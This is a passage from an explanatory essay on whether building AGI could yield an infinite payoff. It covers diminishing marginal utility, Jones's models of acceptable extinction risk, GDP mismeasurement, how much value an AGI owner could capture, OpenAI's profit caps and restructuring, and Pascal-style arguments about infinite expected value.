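| Rise in consumption | Gain if γ = 0.5 | Gain if γ = 1 | Gain if γ = 2 | Gain if γ = 3 |
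|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.495 |
| 100-fold | 18 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.49995 |
| 1,000-fold | 61 | 6.9 | 0.999 | just under 0.5 |
| infinite | infinite | infinite | 1 | 0.5 |

The first extra dollar is worth the same in every column, so a gain of 1 is what doubling someone's consumption would be worth if every extra dollar were worth as much as the first. At γ = 2, infinite consumption would produce a gain of only 1. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would deliver nine tenths of that gain in about nine years.

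Utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1 and has none when γ is 1 or less.

### The risk worth taking for explosive growth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses this function to ask how large a risk of human extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. The answer depends on how good life already is compared with what money can add to it. Economists estimate this from the extra pay people want for dangerous work. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* (Pethokoukis, 2026) gives the example of workers who need $1,000 more a year to accept one extra death per 10,000 of them, and who therefore value a life at $10 million. Jones spreads that sum over 40 remaining years and gets $250,000 a year, about six times what the average American consumes.

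If the utility of being dead is set at zero, this fixes the constant ū. At γ = 2, utility is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's level. Utility is 6 today and would be 7 with infinite consumption, so infinite consumption would make a year of life only one sixth better.

In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. At the start, a year of life is worth six times annual consumption, so the expected loss from another year of AI is 6 percent of a year's consumption. The gain is 10 percent, so it is worth continuing. But a year of life becomes worth more to people as they get richer, and they should stop using AI once it is worth ten times their annual consumption. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, after which consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction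 is 33 percent. With γ = 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57 percent and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, they should never start with either utility function.

That last answer applies to someone with average American consumption. At γ = 2, a person who consumes half as much values a year of life at only 2.5 times their consumption, so a 2 percent risk is as bad for them as losing 5 percent of their consumption, and the gamble looks worth taking. Jones points out that people in poor countries could reasonably want to take risks that people in rich countries would refuse.

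His second model has a single risk of extinction, at the moment people switch the AI on. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
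| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, going from 10 percent growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk of extinction by only about two percentage points. At γ = 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing. That is one reason to prefer a γ above 1, but it is a judgement about what risks people should accept and doesn't measure how much they enjoy their money.

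Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does. In the model, the value of the future is roughly a year's utility divided by the sum of the discount rate and the death rate. Halving the death rate lowers that sum from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which raises the value of the future by a third and would alone justify a 25 percent risk. Almost all of the acceptable risk in the last two columns at γ = 2 or 3 therefore comes from medicine rather than wealth.

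Caring more about the distant future changes the acceptable risk in opposite directions in the two cases. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy more that people care about. If AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. Part of that increase arises because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever. With a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling the length of life would still justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

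Jones calls the annual risks in his first model "completely made up". Both models also treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, which many would dispute. Neither includes the option of waiting until AI is safer. The models' estimates of acceptable risk are too uncertain to guide policy, but they show how much that risk depends on γ.

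### The evidence on γ

Estimates of γ fall on either side of 1 or very close to it. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates from 92 studies of how people save and invest. After correcting for researchers' tendency to publish larger estimates, it puts the average at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. *GATE* (2025), which documents Epoch AI's growth model, uses a γ of about 1.5 and cites an earlier survey in which American estimates imply about 1.7.

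The same survey found that γ tends to be lower in richer countries. *GATE* infers that each doubling of income per person raises 1/γ by roughly 0.13. If that continued, γ would drop below 1 after incomes had risen about ninefold, and the ceiling would disappear. This is a naive extrapolation, since households in rich countries may respond more to interest rates simply because they find it easier to save and borrow. But a constant γ is also an assumption.

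In *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, Hammitt (2026) argues that none of the usual methods measures γ without strong assumptions. Someone who refuses an even chance of doubling or halving their income might do so because extra money would add little to their life or because they dislike risk itself, and we can't tell which from the refusal alone. Similarly, people who save for retirement may want a steady standard of living for its own sake. Some philosophers and economists reply that a rational person should be neutral about risks to their own well-being, in which case their choices between gambles would reveal how much extra money adds to it, but that is a further assumption.

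Asking people directly avoids this problem but creates others. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year, though their overall rating of their lives kept rising with the logarithm of income. Matthew Killingsworth then used a phone app to question more than 33,000 working adults at random moments and found no such plateau. When Kahneman and Killingsworth analysed the data together in 2023, they found that happiness levelled off only among the unhappiest fifth or so, at around $100,000. Killingsworth has since found that people worth millions of dollars are considerably more satisfied than people earning over $500,000 a year.

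So satisfaction shows little sign of levelling off within the range of incomes that exist. It could still have a ceiling, because a curve can rise forever while approaching one. Richard Layard and his colleagues estimated γ at 1.26 from satisfaction surveys in many countries. At that value, extra income would always add some satisfaction, but the first tenfold rise in consumption would bring 45 percent of the gain possible from infinite consumption.

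The surveys also have a ceiling. If each doubling of income added 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, someone who started at 7 would reach the top after ten doublings and could report no further improvement, even if they felt it. Hammitt adds that the method works only if every step on the scale is the same size and means the same thing to everyone.

According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025), academics know little about the worth of extra income to people living on less than about $14,000 or more than about $140,000 a year. Over that tenfold range, a γ of 0.99 gives a gain of 2.33 and a γ of 1.01 gives 2.28, a difference too small for any survey to detect. Yet if income keeps growing, the gain has no limit under the first value and can never exceed 100 under the second, so nobody can tell from present data whether infinite consumption would be infinitely good. The data do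 support the claim that each further doubling adds less than the same sum of money would add today, probably much less.

### Why measured output can mislead

Everything so far treats consumption as one quantity, as if people received more and more of a single good. Real consumption has to be put together from thousands of goods, and statisticians do it by weighting each good's growth by its share of spending:

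g = σ₁·g₁ + σ₂·g₂ + … ,

where σ₁ is the first good's share of spending (a different use of the letter from the elasticity earlier) and g₁ is the growth in its quantity. If a good takes up 20 percent of spending and its quantity rises by 1 percent, it adds 0.2 percent to the total. Real output, or real GDP, applies the same method to everything an economy produces.

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, explains when more real consumption is always better. This would be true if everybody had the same tastes and divided their budget the same way at every income. The order in which goods became plentiful would then make no difference. But people spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they get richer, so more real consumption may not always be better, and the order may matter.

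His example starts with an economy that produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and performances grow by 1 percent a year. People can get only a limited amount of enjoyment from either good. As food becomes abundant, another meal is soon worth almost nothing, so people move their spending to music. If θ in each good's own utility function is 2, and both goods are already plentiful, the ratio of food spending to music spending halves about every 18 years. If spending is evenly split at the start, the economy's growth rate is 3 percent at first, 2.3 percent after 18 years and 1.4 percent after 54 years, and it eventually approaches 1 percent.

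People have as much food as they would have had without the music, and they have the music too. Yet over a century at the final growth rates, real output would rise less than threefold with string quartets and more than 130-fold without them. If the quartets later disappeared, measured output would fall even further. Two countries with identical goods could therefore report very different totals because one used to have music.

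Output can therefore explode without making people much better off. If an AI multiplied the supply of existing goods but never invented a new one, GDP would soar while people's well-being approached the limit of what those goods could provide. Trammell notes that banning the sale of slow-growing things, such as human labour or the use of natural beaches, could have a similar effect. Measured output would then include only the remaining goods and would grow without the slow-growing ones holding it back, though people would be worse off.

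Conversely, people can keep becoming better off without measured growth speeding up. Trammell describes an economy in which goods become free and unlimited one after another, as old books already have. Nobody wants infinitely many copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, so readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. By the time a good's quantity explodes, its share of spending has fallen to zero. In his equations, the shrinking shares exactly cancel the accelerating quantities, so measured growth stays constant for ever. People's utility still rises steadily because the list of free goods gets longer.

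GDP still ranks today's countries fairly well, and Trammell agrees that a person would almost always prefer to live in a country with a higher GDP. But his argument is about choosing between possible futures. Anyone who bets on GDP, as Moll and MacAskill have, could be right about how much AI will change life and still lose the bet.

Trammell nevertheless thinks that very fast measured growth is likely if robots can do everything, including building more robots. He uses the octopus as a benchmark because it shows that an intelligent species can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. He sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as beaches or the human touch, will keep GDP growth from reaching ten times its present rate. His median forecast is that growth will peak at around ten times today's rate, with enormous uncertainty in both directions.

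### New kinds of goods

If each good has its own limit, inventing another raises the total that people can reach. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, write utility as a sum,

U = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … ,

in which each term has a maximum. Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, had reached the maximum for carriages, but he died of an infection at 58 because antibiotics didn't exist at any price. In this model only new or better goods can do much for someone who already has plenty of everything.

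Trammell and Jones estimate how much such goods have added by tracking the value people put on their own lives. In dollars, that value is lifetime utility divided by the utility of an extra dollar. It grew by 6.0 percent a year in the United States from 1940 to 2024. Interest rates suggest that the utility of an extra dollar fell by 3.7 percent a year, so lifetime utility grew by 2.3 percent a year, or about sevenfold over the period. Applying a fixed utility function to the official consumption figures gives only a doubling.

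The sevenfold figure comes from preliminary slides and depends heavily on the choice of interest rate. If the right rate is 4 percentage points above the rate on government bills, lifetime utility has more than halved since 1940. The slides also show lifetime utility falling slightly since 1980, even though that period brought the internet and much better medicine. In a passage Pethokoukis quotes, Trammell and Jones also accept that people may value their lives more because they fear death more, perhaps having stopped believing in heaven. The estimate is more useful as a reason to doubt that the ceiling is fixed than as a measure of how far it has moved.

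Endless invention doesn't guarantee unlimited welfare either, because total welfare stays below a fixed limit if each new good adds only half as much as the one before.

### What one person can enjoy

A person also needs time to enjoy things. In 1965 the economist Gary Becker modelled consumption as something people make by combining goods with their own time, which AI can't manufacture for them. Trammell's book economy leaves this out, since its readers get the full benefit of every free book at once. Somebody awake for 16 hours a day over 80 years has about 467,000 waking hours, enough to read 58,000 books if each takes eight hours and the person does nothing else. Once those hours are full, a new book helps only if it is better than the one it replaces.

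AI could free many of those hours. Americans have around five hours of leisure a day, and machines that took over all paid work and chores could slightly more than double that. They could also give people better things to do with the time. But lifetime enjoyment can't exceed the number of hours multiplied by the value of the best possible hour, and both are finite for a human brain. Attention is a tighter limit than time, because a person with a thousand films to choose from still can't properly watch two at once.

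These limits apply to experiences, but well-being may include more. Hammitt distinguishes the view that well-being consists of experiences from the view that it consists of getting what one wants. A person can want a disease eradicated or a distant planet settled, and can get it without spending any time on it. Satisfying such wants could use far more output than anyone could enjoy personally, but the payoff would still be finite because physical limits cap total value.

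### Longer lives, larger minds and more of them

Extending life raises the limit in proportion. If people kept the death rate of ten-year-olds in rich countries, about 1 in 10,000 a year, they would live for 10,000 years on average. An infinite average would require even accidents to become steadily rarer for ever. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would eventually become unbearably dull for anyone who kept the same character, and if he was right, the later years would add little. Someone whose tastes kept changing might avoid the boredom, but it is less clear that they would still be the same person after 9,000 years.

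Digital minds could escape more of the limits. One that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would fit 80,000 years of experience into 80 calendar years, and a larger one might attend to many things at once. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom suggested in 2021 that some digital minds could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Estimates of γ describe people, so they would not apply to digital minds, which an engineer might design never to tire of having more. No one knows whether any such mind would feel anything.

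The simplest way around the ceiling is to add more beings. In Jones's model, total welfare is the number of people multiplied by each person's utility. Suppose output rises 100-fold and γ is 2. If the same people share the output, each person's utility rises from 6 to 6.99, and total welfare rises by about 17 percent. If the output instead supports 100 times as many people at today's living standard, total welfare rises 100-fold and can keep rising as long as output does.

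Adding up welfare in this way favours large populations over comfortable ones. With the same utility function, a given output produces the most total welfare when each person consumes about $11,000 a year, two sevenths of today's American average. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this method led to a repugnant conclusion, that a big enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all flourished. Others deny that creating a happy being benefits anyone, since nobody would have missed out if it had never existed. Even if welfare is added up this way, most of the gain would go to beings who do not exist yet, and the people who built the AI would be no better off unless they cared about those new lives.

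## How much of the payoff one owner can capture

Even if extra output never became less valuable, the owner of an AGI would get only the value left after customers, rivals, suppliers and governments took their shares. Economists call the owner's share "value capture". People who say that one company could earn an infinite amount usually assume that it would capture all or nearly all of the value.

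### The most an owner could have

Money is a claim on goods and services, so an owner's real income can't exceed what the economy produces. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year. A company with yearly profits of $1,000 trillion at today's prices would have a claim on about ten times what the world produces in a year. If it tried to spend the money, prices would rise until the money bought no more than was for sale. So if output is finite, the owner's gain is finite too, however large the owner's share.

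Selling also requires customers with something to offer in return, and they have less to offer as the owner's share rises. An owner who already had every factory, mine and computer would have nothing left to buy from other people except their companionship or obedience. Profit would then be of little use to the owner, whose gain would be the output itself, most of which one person couldn't enjoy.

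Customers' alternatives limit what an owner can charge. Suppose a company spends $800 running an AI system to do accounting work that would cost the customer $50,000 if a person did it. Without a rival, the company could charge almost $50,000. If another company offers the same service for $1,000, the owner can charge no more than that, and earns at most $200. The customer then keeps at least $49,000 of the $49,200 gain, more than 99 percent, even though the system is just as capable.

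### Who takes the rest

Rivals can hire the leading developer's staff, read its published research, or train their own models on the answers its model gives. Patents and secrecy slow rivals but rarely stop them for long.

Suppliers of scarce inputs can take much of the profit that remains after AI firms compete. If several firms have equally good AI, and each earns $10 from an hour on a chip that costs $2 to run, they will bid up the rent until nearly all of the $8 difference goes to the chip's owner. Once chips are plentiful, that gain may go to the owners of power stations or land instead. A single AI developer with no competitors could bargain harder, since its suppliers would have nowhere else to sell.

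Governments can tax the remaining profit, regulate prices or seize the company. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) classify the main proposals for sharing the gains with everyone. They consider these proposals because they think AGI could leave people without savings unable to support themselves.

Competition can make an owner's infinite payoff finite, because it can push the owner's share towards zero as output grows. For example, if output doubles while the share halves, the owner's profit stays the same. A tax alone would not make the payoff finite, because an owner who keeps 70 percent of an infinite sum still has an infinite sum.

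### What innovators have kept

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated how much of an innovation's benefit the innovator typically keeps. He couldn't observe the benefit and profit from every invention, so he compared profits with productivity growth in American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators initially kept about 7 percent. If an invention saved a firm $10, for example, competition would force the firm to cut its price by $9.30, leaving it 70 cents. He also estimated that this share shrank by about 20 percent a year, and that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the benefit overall.

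To see how the numbers fit together, suppose an innovation brings the same benefit every year for ever. The innovator's share of the total present value is then

a·r / (r + d),

where a is the initial share, r is the discount rate and d is the rate at which the advantage wears off. With a at 7 percent and d at 20 percent, a discount rate of about 9 percent gives 2.2 percent, and a rate of 5 percent gives 1.4.

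The wearing-off has a further consequence for infinite payoffs. If the yearly benefit grows at a rate g, profits that start at D dollars a year have a present value of about

D / (r + d − g).

If the yearly benefit to the world grows at a rate (g) equal to the discount rate (r), its present value is infinite. The owner's profit still has a finite present value, unless the owner's advantage lasts forever. If that advantage erodes by 20 percent a year (d), the profit is worth only five times its first-year amount.

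*Who Gains from Innovation?*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of Nordhaus's paper, suggests that the dot-com bubble arose partly because investors overestimated how much of the benefit internet companies could keep. Nordhaus added estimates for major industries in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005). An alchemist commits the fallacy if he values the gold he will make at the current price, because making gold easily would lower that price.

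The 2.2 percent is an average over very different innovations that raise productivity. Some, such as better management and publicly funded research, often have no owner who could charge for them, so a company with a secret or a strong patent may keep far more than the average. AGI could also, unlike most inventions, produce the next ones. An owner who used it to stay permanently ahead would have a d of zero, so the owner's share would stay at its initial level. An owner who started with 50 percent would capture half of the total payoff.

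Even at the historical share of 2.2 percent, innovators would capture about $300 trillion of Russell's $13.5 quadrillion, or almost three years of world output. All the innovators would have to share that amount.

### Prices, rivals and revenue in AI

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen much faster than most prices do. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the cost of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a standard test of knowledge. That cost fell from $20 per million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024. Epoch AI found in 2025 that prices for a fixed level of performance had been falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

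According to those figures, customers soon get old abilities almost free. Developers' margins haven't necessarily collapsed, because better chips and smaller models have also cut costs. Developers can also keep charging high prices for their newest models, as long as customers will pay for the improvement.

How long a new model keeps its lead depends partly on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. A year later, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average lag at about three months. Open models may do better on published tests than in real work, so the practical lag could be longer. But even a one-year lag would be much shorter than the roughly three years an advantage takes to halve at Nordhaus's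 rate of decay.

Revenue is also a poor guide to what an owner keeps. The Information reported that OpenAI took in about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and spent about $6.7 billion on research and development. Its revenue has since grown several-fold, so these figures describe an early stage of the business. Altman wrote in a letter published by OpenAI (2025) that making its services widely available required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions.

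A company that loses money now could still make huge profits later, because much of its spending is an investment in future models. But the investment pays off only if the company can eventually charge well above its running costs, which is difficult when rivals have similar models.

### How one owner might keep most of it

All this evidence comes from a race between closely matched firms. People who expect one owner to capture most of the payoff think the race could end.

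Self-improvement is one way an owner could capture a larger share. In the worked example of explosive growth, where the growth rate rises in proportion to the level, a quantity that starts at 1 reaches 100 after 33 years. A rival that follows the same equation but starts at 0.9 has reached only about 8 by then. The leader started about 11 percent ahead and now has about twelve times as much, whereas with ordinary exponential growth it would still be about 11 percent ahead.

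The calculation assumes that the follower can't copy the leader, and that AI improves faster the better it gets. In *Miller's Singularity Rising*, a review of a book by the economist James Miller, Hanson doubts that one human-level AI could make itself more powerful than the rest of the world within weeks. Miller's arguments include the possibility of tiny self-copying factories that double every hour, but Hanson doesn't see how these arguments lead to such a short timescale.

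Owning computing power could give a more durable advantage than owning better software. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computers, so a company with 90 percent of the world's computing power would collect about 90 percent of that income even if everyone had the same software. But the company would first have to acquire the chips and electricity, which other companies and governments also want.

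The most direct way for one owner to capture the payoff is to control the state. A company that commanded the police, the courts and an army of machines could take what it wanted without selling anything, and could outlaw its competitors. But a government that saw a company about to gain such power would have a strong reason to take the AI for itself, and could use its existing army to do so.

### OpenAI's limit on profits

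Altman said in a 2019 interview that if OpenAI succeeded in building AGI, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". He added that this "is for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". The blogger thezvi quotes the remark in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

A light cone is the region of space and time that anything starting from here could reach. According to current physics, only a finite part of the universe is reachable, so even this payoff would probably be finite. In his remark, Altman also doesn't distinguish between creating all that value and collecting it.

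OpenAI (2019) limited its investors' returns by setting up a "capped-profit" company under the control of its original nonprofit. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could get no more than $1 billion. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected that if it succeeded, it would bring in orders of magnitude more than it would owe its investors and employees.

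The 100-fold limit applied only to the first round. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated the later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were down to "single digits". Press reports in 2023 said that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, but OpenAI did not confirm this. At that rate the cap would double about every four years, so in the long run it would limit only investments that grow faster than 20 percent a year.

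In May 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would abandon the caps and give everyone ordinary stock. He wrote that the caps "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many AGI companies. By this reasoning, competition would limit how much of the payoff OpenAI's investors could capture, so the caps were no longer needed.

Raising money was another reason. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* quotes a letter from OpenAI's lawyers saying that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the company's unusual structure. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, told an OpenAI forum that the restructuring had removed the biggest bottleneck to advancing AI, access to computing power.

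Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covered the restructuring, argued in *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* that removing the caps implied investors had high expectations. That is reasonable, but those expectations need not have involved AGI. An investor whose returns were capped at a single-digit multiple of their investment would want the cap removed even if they expected OpenAI only to become as valuable as the largest existing technology companies.

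The change took effect on 28 October 2025, after regulators had agreed to it with what Lovely, in *Reporting on OpenAI's restructuring*, calls "some strings attached". OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the resulting ownership:

| Owner | Share of the company |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (the former nonprofit parent) | 26% |
| Microsoft | about 27% |
| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% |

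The Foundation still controls the company, and its stake was worth about $130 billion when the whole company was valued at $500 billion. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The price would have to grow by nearly 17 percent a year to reach that level.

The new arrangement matters most if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable. Under the old one, once investors and employees had reached their caps, every further dollar belonged to the nonprofit. Now about 74 cents of each dollar belongs to Microsoft, employees and other investors, before counting any extra shares from the warrant. The new structure also has no equivalent of the caps, which would have kept the investors' share finite even if profit were infinite.

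### Whether the money would still buy anything

An owner could also succeed in building AGI and find that the money it earns is worthless. Miller argues in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012) that a firm that builds AGI might earn trillions for its investors or destroy the value of money. In an interview with Muehlhauser, *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, he simplifies the possible outcomes to three. In "Unsuccessful", the firm fails and its investors lose money. In "Riches", it succeeds and they become enormously wealthy. In "Foom", the AGI quickly makes money meaningless by ending scarcity, creating a strange world that doesn't use money, or killing everyone.

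Miller argues that a selfish investor will ignore Foom, since no other investment would have paid off in that case either. Suppose a firm's project has a 10 percent chance of Riches and a 90 percent chance of being Unsuccessful. The firm then finds a more dangerous plan, with the same 10 percent chance of Riches but an 80 percent chance of Foom and a 10 percent chance of being Unsuccessful. Given that money keeps its value, the chance of Riches rises from one in ten to one in two. The shares look five times as attractive to the investor, although the firm is no more likely to succeed and may have become far more likely to destroy the world.

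Muehlhauser objected that investors could refuse to fund such a project. Miller compared it to a mine that contains a precious metal and perhaps a monster that would destroy civilisation. If one small investor stays away, somebody else will pay for the digging, and the monster is just as likely to wake. The investor bears that risk either way, so they might as well have a share of the metal.

In a reply printed with Miller's chapter, Hanson accepted the logic but called the assumptions extreme, because they require a single public company to develop the whole system at once and remake the world overnight. He expected many firms to compete to make small parts. He added that a controlling shareholder manages 83 percent of private firms, and that such a person would probably consider outcomes in which money lost its value. Miller conceded that his analysis is worthless if Foom is sufficiently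 unlikely, but he considered the chance significant.

If AGI made goods unlimited, it is hard to see how it could bring its owner infinite wealth, because nobody would need to pay for the goods and shares in the company that made them would be worth nothing. Altman seems to have had something like this in mind when he said, according to Fortune (2023), that he could imagine many ways in which AGI "breaks capitalism". OpenAI has also warned, in a line that thezvi quotes, that it could be hard to tell what money will be for once AGI exists.

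### Why capital might matter more

Rudolf Laine takes the opposite view in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. He argues that abundance will be finite however sharp the change, so somebody will have to decide who gets what. Unless a single AI system plans the whole economy, people and machines will keep trading, and there will be prices.

He then argues that money will buy more than it does now. Rich people today struggle to turn money into results because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often devoted to their own projects. Laine's example is Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, which is far behind SpaceX despite being founded two years earlier. An AI researcher has none of these drawbacks. Once one exists, anyone with enough computers can run copies of it, which will work on whatever the buyer wants.

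Most other people would lose their main source of influence, their work. States have treated their citizens better over the past few centuries partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Laine writes that this incentive would disappear if machines did both jobs. He doesn't expect politics to equalise wealth either, since large reductions in inequality have historically followed wars, revolutions, state collapse or pandemics. People who owned a lot of capital when AI replaced labour would have a permanent advantage.

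Laine is less worried about poverty. He calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, 1 percent of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000.

Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* how the advantage could keep growing. Rich people save a larger share of their income, and large fortunes earn higher returns because they can pay for better managers. Suppose one fortune starts at 1 percent of the world's wealth and grows by 7 percent a year, while everyone else's grows by 6 percent. After about 490 years, it would be half of the total, assuming that no heir divides, squanders or loses it.

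Many commenters on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* dispute how useful the capital would be. One says that a person with half a planet and a staff of superintelligent servants could do almost everything that the owner of a whole planet could. Another answers that extra resources might allow a life twice as long. Others doubt that the richest competitor always wins, citing Google, which had more money, data and computers than OpenAI or Anthropic and still fell behind them for a time. But if everyone can copy the same AI researcher, a small rival loses the advantage of having better people, so the example is weaker evidence about the world Laine describes.

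The replies also discuss which capital would keep its value. A nuclear power plant that runs AI systems should be worth a lot, while a stack of banknotes may not be. Even the power plant is worth something to its owner only while others respect the title to it. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* describes how revolutionaries took the nobles' property by force. It also describes how owners can lose a fortune without force, when a few insiders make the laws so complicated that the other owners lose their rights by due process.

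## What happens to decisions when a payoff is treated as infinite

Even a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite payoff has an infinite expected value. So someone who insists that such a payoff is possible can say that AGI is infinitely worth pursuing, even if they accept that output, ability and value probably have limits and that the owner would keep only part of the gain. But by the same reasoning, every other option with any chance of an infinite payoff is equally good.

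### Pascal's wager and its rivals

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal used this reasoning in the seventeenth century as a reason to bet on God. Let p be the probability that God exists. If God rewards believers with infinite happiness, and believers get some finite amount f if there is no God, the expected value of believing is

p·∞ + (1 − p)·f = ∞.

An unbeliever gets only finite amounts either way, so believing wins however small p is, as long as it is above zero.

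Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* explains why an infinite reward for believing in God wouldn't make believing the best choice. Suppose you toss a coin and believe only if it lands heads. Half of an infinite payoff is still infinite, so this plan has the same expected value as simply believing. So does believing only if you win a lottery with a million tickets. Similarly, if AGI has an infinite payoff, funding a laboratory with a 90 percent chance of building it has the same expected value as funding one with a one-in-a-billion chance, or buying a lottery ticket and promising to fund a laboratory if it wins. If every action has some tiny chance of leading to AGI, all actions tie, and the infinite payoff gives nobody a reason to spend money on AI instead of on a holiday.

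Pascal's critics also point out that other gods might offer infinite rewards to their own followers. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* traces this "many-gods objection" to the eighteenth-century philosopher Denis Diderot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* includes rivals that aren't gods, such as "supreme pleasure machines" that would reward people whatever they believed. It also mentions a "perverse master" who punishes those who bet on him and rewards those who don't. AGI could resemble the perverse master if rushing to build it ruined the chance of building a better one later. Waiting would then have infinite expected value too.

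An obvious reply is that a 90 percent chance of an infinite payoff must be better than a 10 percent chance. Mathematicians have number systems in which half of an infinite quantity is smaller than the whole, and Hájek and Jackson discuss versions of the wager that use them. In those systems infinity plus one is also larger than infinity, so something could be better than salvation, which Pascal thought was the best thing possible. Supporters of AGI can accept that more easily, since few of them claim that nothing could be better than AGI.

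They would still have to accept a stranger consequence, which Beckstead and Thomas call "generalized infinity obsession" in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023). Suppose one policy gives a 10 percent chance of the infinite payoff and a finite utopia otherwise, while another gives a 10.0000001 percent chance of the infinite payoff and nothing otherwise. They would have to rank the second policy higher, because even the slightest increase in the chance of the infinite payoff would outweigh any finite good.

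The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* lists the objection that infinite values make no sense in decision theory. The standard theory assumes that if you prefer a prize to a dollar, and a dollar to nothing, some chance of the prize is worth exactly a dollar to you. If the prize is infinite, any chance above zero is worth more than a dollar and a zero chance is worth less, so no chance is worth exactly a dollar.

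### An infinite loss on the other side

AI might also cause human extinction, which some people count as an infinite loss. Someone who expects a 90 percent chance of an infinite gain and a 10 percent chance of an infinite loss has to calculate 0.9·∞ − 0.1·∞, which is undefined. Replacing both infinities with a large number N gives 0.8N, which rises without limit as N grows. But if the loss is N² instead, the sum is 0.9N − 0.1N², which falls without limit. Someone who knows only that both outcomes are infinite can't determine which calculation to use.

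The philosopher Derek Leben, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, puts infinite losses on both sides. He first argues that any plausible chance of AI destroying humanity outweighs every finite benefit. He then adds that humanity might die out because it had failed to build AI. In his view the two infinite losses "cancel each other out", leaving finite benefits such as an end to poverty and disease, so people should build AI. (Hájek and Jackson cite the essay as an argument against AI, which is only its first half.)

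The losses cancel only if extinction is equally likely with and without AI. Suppose extinction is a loss of L, and its probability is 10 percent with AI and 5 percent without. Building AI is then worthwhile only if its other benefits exceed 0.05·L, which they don't if L is large enough. If the probabilities are reversed, building AI is worthwhile even without the other benefits. The decision therefore still depends on which probability is higher, even when the losses are treated as infinite.

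### An infinite average from finite prizes

Expected value can be infinite even if every possible payoff is finite. The best-known example is the St Petersburg game, which goes back to a letter that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. In the modern version, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected value is

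½·2 + ¼·4 + ⅛·8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

A player who maximised expected value would pay any price to play the game once, even though the chance of winning $4 or less is three in four.

A forecast of the payoff from AGI could have the same structure. If each possible payoff is twice the previous one and half as likely, the expected value is infinite. If each is a third as likely as the previous one, the same prizes have an expected value of $4. Nobody has data on such extreme outcomes, so nobody can tell from experience which ratio is closer to the truth.

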